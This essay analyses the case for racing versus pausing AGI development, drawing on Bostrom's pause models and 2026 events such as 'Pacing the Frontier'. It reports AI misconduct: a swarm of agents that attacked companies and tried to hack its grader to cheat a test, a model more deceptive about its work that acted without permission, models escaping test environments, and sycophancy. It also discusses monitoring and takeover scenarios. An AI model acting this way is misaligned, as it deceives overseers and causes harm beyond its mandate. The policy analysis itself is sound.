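A company that builds AGI can wait before launching it. Bostrom relies on this when he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in many of the situations he models, meaning that developers should hurry only until AGI exists. His advice is the most careful version of the case for speed because it accepts that a hasty launch is dangerous.

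### Before and after AGI exists

Bostrom divides the time before AGI's large-scale deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2 is any deliberate wait after that. He thinks people have little control over the length of Phase 1, which depends on how hard AGI is to build and on investment driven by competition. Company leaders or governments may have more control over how long Phase 2 lasts.

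During Phase 1, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their findings carry over. Once AGI exists, they can run the real system in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, raise its abilities gradually and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall". But researchers would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would soon slow.

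His earlier timing formula used one constant rate of safety progress. For this model he divides Phase 2 into four periods with different rates.

| Period | Length | Risk removed per year | Share of the original risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. If AGI were ready today and period 2c removed 5% a year, the best pause would be

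- none if the risk is 1%,
- 3.6 months if it is 5%,
- 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%,
- 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

These pauses end exactly when progress slows. For example, a developer facing a 20% risk should pause for the first 1.3 years, while progress is fast, but another year of progress at 5% would not be worth the deaths and delayed benefits.

Bostrom again assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. At the more realistic 1%, the best pause is still 1.3 years for a 20% risk, but it grows to more than five years for a 50% risk. But if systems just short of AGI helped people make biological weapons and doubled the death rate Bostrom assumes, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall to 6.6 months in his tables.

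### How the model supports hurrying

Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of it each year until then. If developers wait the five years and then pause for the best length of time, 9.4 months, they launch with a risk of about 9.4%. If they could somehow build AGI today and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10.5%. Hurrying would add only about one percentage point of risk, and it comes out ahead in Bostrom's model.

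The result depends on the developer being able to take the whole pause. In early 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. The next table applies his rates to a developer with a three-month lead and to one that can wait fifteen months.

| | Three-month pause | Fifteen-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that the pause removes | 26% | 47% |
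| Risk at launch if AGI is built today | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| Risk at launch if AGI is built in five years | 11.5% | 8.2% |

A three-month pause is worthwhile, since it captures 55% of the safety gain of a fifteen-month pause. But for an AGI built today, the other twelve months would lower the risk by a further 4.2 percentage points, which would prevent about 340 million deaths on average. Roughly 62 million people die in a year, so the longer pause is better even for someone who counts only people now alive.

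Bostrom's best argument is that time after AGI exists improves safety far more than time before it. In the table, a developer that builds AGI today and pauses for fifteen months launches more safely than one that takes five more years and pauses for three months. But building AGI today and pausing for only three months gives the worst result in the table, and that is the schedule a close race would most likely produce.

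Competition makes it hard to wait longer than the lead lasts. Suppose the leader has paused for three months when a rival finishes its own AGI and prepares to launch at once, with a risk of 20%. The leader's system now carries a risk of 14.8%. Everyone would be better off if both companies waited another year, but if the rival won't wait, the leader does better to launch first. Bostrom hopes that clear evidence of danger might persuade the rival to stop too.

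To pause for fifteen months without being overtaken, a developer with a three-month lead would have to gain another year on rivals that may also be hurrying. Haste may also make the system more dangerous. Bostrom's model doesn't include this effect, and counts only the loss of the safety work that researchers would have done in the skipped years. If careless work raised the starting risk from 20% to 27%, a three-month pause would only bring it back to 20%.

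Someone who favours speed could reply that AGI will do safety research much faster than Bostrom assumes. If it worked five times as fast as he assumes, it would do fifteen months of work in three. That could happen, but some of the work would still take people time, as the long wait for the o3 results suggests.

### Letting tests set the date

In a further model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the developer knows how risky its system is. When AGI becomes ready, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test. So a very dangerous system will usually fail, but the test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

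By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. The developer should then lower its estimate to about 24% if the system passes, or raise it to about 64% if the system fails. At Bostrom's rates, the first test comes a little over two months after AGI is ready, the second after seven months and the third after about twenty. A three-month lead therefore leaves time for one test.

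Testing improves the expected result in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch. In one, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, but the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. The best plan is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, so nobody can set the launch date in advance.

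Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results change what they do. A developer that has promised investors a launch in March, or expects a rival to launch in April, may be neither.

Developers also have to recognise when Phase 2 has begun. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, mentions the objection that pausing only at the end is like trying to catch a falling knife, where grabbing too early or too late gets you hurt. It may not be obvious when AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he was right, Phase 2 had already begun without most of the world noticing.

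### What goes wrong in a hurry

Racing to build AGI can shorten safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true, but automated tests help least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

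The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This shows that a developer can avoid one of its usual steps by deciding that a model does not need it, though it does not show that OpenAI skipped any tests.

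A developer in a hurry is also tempted to explain away bad results. Later in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI reported that some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. The company relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

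The company had real evidence on both sides, so nobody had to be dishonest for that to happen. Under more pressure, a developer might repeat a failed test. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 64% risk of catastrophe has a 36% chance of passing a single test. If the developer runs the test up to three times and accepts any pass, the chance rises to 74%.

Some of the danger comes before any release. An AGI that escaped from a laboratory during the pause would be operating in the outside world before its developers had decided to launch it. Bostrom's model leaves this out because it has a catastrophe only at launch, and so treats Phase 2 as a safe time to study the system. A company may use a new model for its own research long before customers see it, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so from test environments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*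 (2026) mentions models that accidentally had internet access at a stage of testing when they should have had none.

Developers have begun to treat internal use as a kind of deployment. OpenAI now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, and monitors everything the models do, including their written reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new model to train later ones. At Bostrom's fastest rate, two weeks would remove about 5% of the risk.

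Finally, a developer may be unable to undo a launch. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own computers. It was more cautious with a model whose weights it planned to publish, and in July 2025 it delayed the release for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that the company could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI's Aidan Clark, who led the work, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but said the company's standard for open models was high (quoted in TechCrunch, 2025). OpenAI published the weights in August. A misaligned AGI might be just as hard to recall even if its developer never published its weights, because it could copy itself elsewhere.

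### Finished models that stayed in the laboratory

The clearest case of restraint is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Beaumont (2026) calls the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, whereas Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

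Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of what its tests had found, as Bostrom's condition requires.

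The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a different outcome. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model 27 days later. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports Altman saying that the extra time went into meeting the safety and alignment standards that such a capable model required. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its rules on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

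GPT-6 Astra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its instructions, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. The better behaviour evidently counted for more. Both decisions fit a simple rule of releasing a model if it behaves better in tests than the last one did. That rule gives staff a clear reason to object when a new model behaves worse. It is much less useful for AGI, which could behave better than every earlier model and still be too dangerous to launch.

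It was also easier for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and expected its next models to be more capable than the one it had dropped. OpenAI also had reasons to appear careful. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Several senior safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Staff who are willing to resign give a company a reason to wait, and competition for researchers can strengthen that reason. But the first company to build AGI would give up far more by waiting than OpenAI did in September.

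Anthropic has also held back finished models. CyberScoop reports that, according to Amodei, the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough. Its better-known six-week delay postpones training rather than a release. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted that delay. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

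In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic is using those six weeks in Phase 1, when extra time reduces risk the least. If risk falls by 5% a year, six weeks removes about 0.6% of it, compared with 13% just after AGI exists. Taken strictly, his argument implies that the company should save its lead for later. But a company may find it easier to put off training a model than to leave a finished AGI unused while rivals catch up, and a company that has never practised waiting may not manage it when it matters most.

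### What developers can learn only by releasing

People who want faster deployment can reasonably reply that some faults appear only in use. Suppose a model behaves badly in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding the fault, but customers who hold 100,000 conversations a day will see it about ten times daily. GPT-4o's flattery was such a fault. OpenAI had no test for it, and users complained almost immediately.

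Releasing AI also lets schools, banks and governments learn what it can do by dealing with it. Bostrom lists as one drawback of a pause that the world would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems. He also concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than on a single launch day, although he expects his reasoning to still apply.

Gradual release is one way to be "slow to berth". A developer can offer a system to a few hundred customers, then to a few thousand, and withhold its most dangerous abilities until it has seen how people use the rest. OpenAI did some of this when it made GPT-6 Astra refuse more hacking requests from accounts it considered risky. But five stages of three months each would take fifteen months, and if the developer had only a three-month lead, a rival could overtake it during the second stage.

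As with the lifts in Barnett's argument, the method works only for faults that people survive, and a system that tried to take control once in 10,000 conversations would need to succeed only once. A misaligned AGI might also behave well at every early stage, because it would have few opportunities to gain power and would detect that people were watching. The case for gradual release is therefore strong for weaker models, while mistakes still do little damage, but developers would need good evidence that AGI was safe before the first customer used it.

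## Can AGI development be slowed without making things worse?

A developer can take its time testing AGI only if its rivals wait too, so slow deployment depends on someone slowing the whole field. Many supporters of racing doubt that anyone could do this well. They only have to show that the realistic alternatives are worse than racing, not that racing is safe.

Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A slowdown that works would cut the risk to 10%, but one that backfires, perhaps by giving a careless developer the lead, would raise it to 30%. Racing is then safer only if a slowdown is more likely to backfire than to work. Two people can agree on all three risks and still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how likely a slowdown is to backfire.

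### Building the brakes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for people's ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage, researchers need enough time to make the next one safe. AI may end up doing most of that research, but it will need time too. In his view, anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still rejects slowing down, has in effect decided that in those cases "our plan is to die".

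A supporter of racing could reply that there are also cases where humanity survives only if a careful developer hurries. So the argument doesn't establish that anyone should slow down today. It does support Carlsmith's more modest proposal of "building the brakes", which is that governments and companies should make sure they could slow AI down if the evidence got worse.

Employees of leading AI companies have asked for much the same thing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist yet. One researcher who commented on the statement added that this would work only if countries did it together,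 and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

### Four ways to slow down

| | What it requires | How others could check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company spends its lead on safety | A lead, and directors willing to spend it | Outside evaluators in the company | A rival catches up |
| Leading companies agree to go slower | A shared limit that competition law allows | Evaluators in every company, and counts of the chips used for research | Someone cheats or stays out |
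| A government halts work in its own country | A new law | Inspections and whistleblowers | Foreign developers take the lead |
| Countries ban the work everywhere | A treaty that includes the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections and spies | Hidden projects, or an enforcer with too much power |

A company acting alone has to choose carefully what to stop. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. To put off those capabilities by the full six weeks, the company would also have to stop its capabilities research, and it would lose far more of its lead.

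An agreement between companies would protect each from being overtaken by the others. But competition law generally forbids rivals from restricting supply together, and if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for six months, their customers could reasonably call it a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

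The companies would also need a measurable limit. Amodei wants to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. That cap would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but nobody yet has a reliable way to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities.

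A government can force every company in its territory to stop. According to Smith, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. But a national ban doesn't bind other countries, so how long it delays AGI depends on how far ahead the country is.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China. If American developers stop completely and Chinese developers don't, China catches up in nine months. If the Americans work at half speed instead, their lead lasts 18 months, during which they make nine months' worth of progress. Either way, they have delayed AGI by nine months.

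Amodei hoped slowing down could give alignment work "an extra year or two". He also estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On these figures, American companies probably can't gain that much time unless China slows down too. That could happen by agreement, or because the United States withholds chips. If export controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, a nine-month lead would allow an 18-month halt. Amodei wants tighter controls for this reason, though they might also make China less willing to negotiate.

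Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government looked for ways to slow China down.

### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares would go further, with an international treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want governments to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban,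 with air strikes if necessary.

Eight Nvidia H100s, which were among the best chips of 2024, would take about a thousand years to do the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run.

But suppose researchers find better methods that cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable model by two thirds every year. After ten years, the eight chips could do the job in about six days. If a ban on research reduced the yearly saving to a quarter, they would instead need almost 60 years. Carlsmith points out that better algorithms make any chips that escape a ban more and more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to include research in the ban, though inspectors would find that part hardest to enforce.

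Arms control offers precedents for trying to limit both AI chips and algorithms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. The American–Soviet missile treaty of 1987 let each side inspect the other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Chips, like missiles, are relatively easy to monitor, because few factories can make the best ones and a large cluster uses as much electricity as a town. Algorithms are harder to monitor, as germ weapons are, because a small team can work on them almost anywhere.

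Carlsmith thinks a complete halt ("red-lighting") would be easier to design than an agreement that also lets safety research continue and approves new systems once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). Suppose an American company wants permission to train a safer model. Chinese inspectors might need to see how the training works before they could agree, but the Americans would be least willing to show them that. Governments could start with a halt and work out the approval process later. If the halt began to break down after two years, though, they would need that process quickly.

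### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The harms fall into four groups.

| When the harm arises | What could happen |
|---|---|
| During a campaign for a pause | Nothing bad happens and people stop believing the warnings; governments notice AI's strategic value and compete harder; some activists turn violent; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers; officials pass rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger |
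| In a pause with gaps | Work moves underground or to less careful countries; armies take over; countries cheat or accuse each other of cheating |
| In a pause that holds | A recession makes people more hostile to each other; dangers that better AI could have reduced last longer; enforcement makes governments more totalitarian; an overhang builds up; the pause never ends |
| In a pause that comes too early | People decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help |

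Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by persuading people to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

The failure of an earlier campaign to pause AI development did not prevent later calls to slow down. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies ignored it, and no catastrophe followed. Bostrom's reasoning implies that the people who had warned of danger should have lost credibility, and perhaps some did. But three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow down, and their bosses soon joined them.

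Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early, because models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, timing is a much weaker objection to a pause now than it was then.

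Cheating is a more serious problem, and the danger depends on how long a secret project would take. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 30% chance of finding it each year. A one-year project would have a 70% chance of staying hidden, and an eight-year project about a 6% chance. A ban is easier to enforce while cheaters need many chips and many years, so governments that want to keep a ban available have a reason to prepare for it before better algorithms make secret projects quick.

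They could also catch more cheats by watching people more closely, but that would worsen another of Bostrom's dangers. Inspecting large data centres doesn't intrude much on most people's lives, but searching for eight chips in a basement, or for forbidden ideas in a researcher's notes, requires the powers of a police state. Better algorithms would push enforcement towards such searches, because building AGI would take fewer and fewer chips.

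Carlsmith shares this worry. His biggest concerns are that international restraint could concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. He also worries about a backlash against restrictions that do little for safety. Even so, he thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would be using a lot of restraint.

Racing can concentrate power too, since the winner may end up with a superintelligence that nobody else can match. An agency that only tracked chips to enforce a halt would be much less powerful than that winner, but one that also ran the world's only approved AGI project would have both police powers and a superintelligence. So people who fear concentrated power have more reason to oppose a single international project than to oppose a halt.

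Moving AGI development abroad is also harder than it might seem. A company can open an office in another country in a few weeks, but it still needs advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers. Carlsmith sees this dependence as a major source of leverage. That leverage would weaken if China learned to make equally good chips, and it doesn't help against a government that moves the work into its own army.

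### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The heads of the leading companies took up the idea of slowing down on 12 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. That morning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about how much caution AI development needs.

One was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

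His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack its grader. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers.

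He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
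- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Amodei stressed that companies would keep training models and making technical progress under "pacing." But they would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

The leaders of the other companies responded within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, was a little more guarded: "The details need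 working through, but the direction is correct."

Washington was less welcoming. Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown, as Smith reported two days later, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". (Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves.)

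Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, which set no limit on the pace of development. The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, which Amodei welcomed.

China had at first been hostile, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. That is some evidence for Bostrom's fear that talk of a pause could make countries compete harder. The hotline is evidence against it, as is November's essay in the Communist Party's journal about the danger of an intelligence explosion.

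### Doubts about the messengers

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, thought much of what the executives said was reasonable. But in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) argued that they had mixed sincere worry with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He thinks struggles over limited resources can push any person, company or country towards grandiosity, so he rejects the idea that the world divides into good guys and bad guys and that the main task is to get AGI "into the right hands".

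Goertzel's objection applies just as much to the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI. If competition changes the people who take part in it, today's leaders can't rely on the good intentions they started with. Musk, for instance, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year.

Karpf points out that Amodei also had a commercial interest in the slowdown he proposed. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so a slower race would have helped it stay ahead. Karpf thought Amodei was right about the danger of a race to the bottom, but noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November. A proposal can be good even if the person making it would profit from it, but somebody else should then decide how much development should slow.

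Karpf was also unimpressed by Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that the supervisors get results because the government can punish a bank, while an evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power.

Smith complained instead that the people calling for a slowdown still had to properly frighten both the sceptics and China. This fits the trust dilemma between countries, since China would need to believe in the danger before it had a reason to hold back. American executives who also want to stay ahead of China may not persuade it.

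### What had changed by December

Amodei answered some of this on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. He asked Congress to make outside evaluators compulsory and to let the government block both releases and internal training, which would give the evaluators the force Karpf had said they lacked. He also proposed that companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He thought an initial wait of 60 to 90 days was about right, and an agency could extend it. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

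Anthropic adopted its own wait as an experiment, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals. Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Lifland, who likes the idea, has estimated how much time such a wait would gain if companies applied it throughout the takeoff.

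| Length of the wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These median estimates are very uncertain, but even the longer wait would provide well under half the year or two Amodei hoped for.

Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85. He optimistically assumes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous abilities, so the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

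Amodei disputes the charge that his company is doing too little. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that he called its six-week delay in training "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and his critic can both be right, because when one company slows down alone, the delay often costs it a large part of its lead and is still far too short to solve alignment.

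In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this pushes others to race too. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard, which states could exceed.

The other companies had moved less far. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. The limits would change over time. Constantin notes that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, but his company was getting good results from self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

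### Using a small field to slow down

The September episode gives some of the strongest support to the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI. There were so few potential AGI developers that the heads of four rival companies could endorse the same idea in a single day. Hadshar and Lintz had expected such agreement to be easier in a small field.

But those leaders used this advantage to argue for going slower. Someone who trusts today's developers more than their successors should presumably also trust today's developers on how fast to go, at least when their advice goes against their interest in selling more AI. Altman's agreement is especially awkward for supporters of racing because he had given one of the best-known arguments for building AGI soon.

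Someone who favors racing could reply that the chance to coordinate won't last, since more companies will catch up. That is a good reason to reach an agreement quickly. If four companies can agree on a limit this year and twelve could not do so in 2030, the four should negotiate now, and building faster would leave them less time to do it.

They had not settled on one by early December, though Anthropic had bound itself to a two-week wait. A supporter of racing can fairly say that this generation has shown it can agree in public, but not yet that it can keep an agreement that requires sacrifice. The steps so far are also too small to test whether a careful company would lose the lead by slowing down, because a delay of two or three days in dangerous capabilities gives a rival very little time to overtake anyone.
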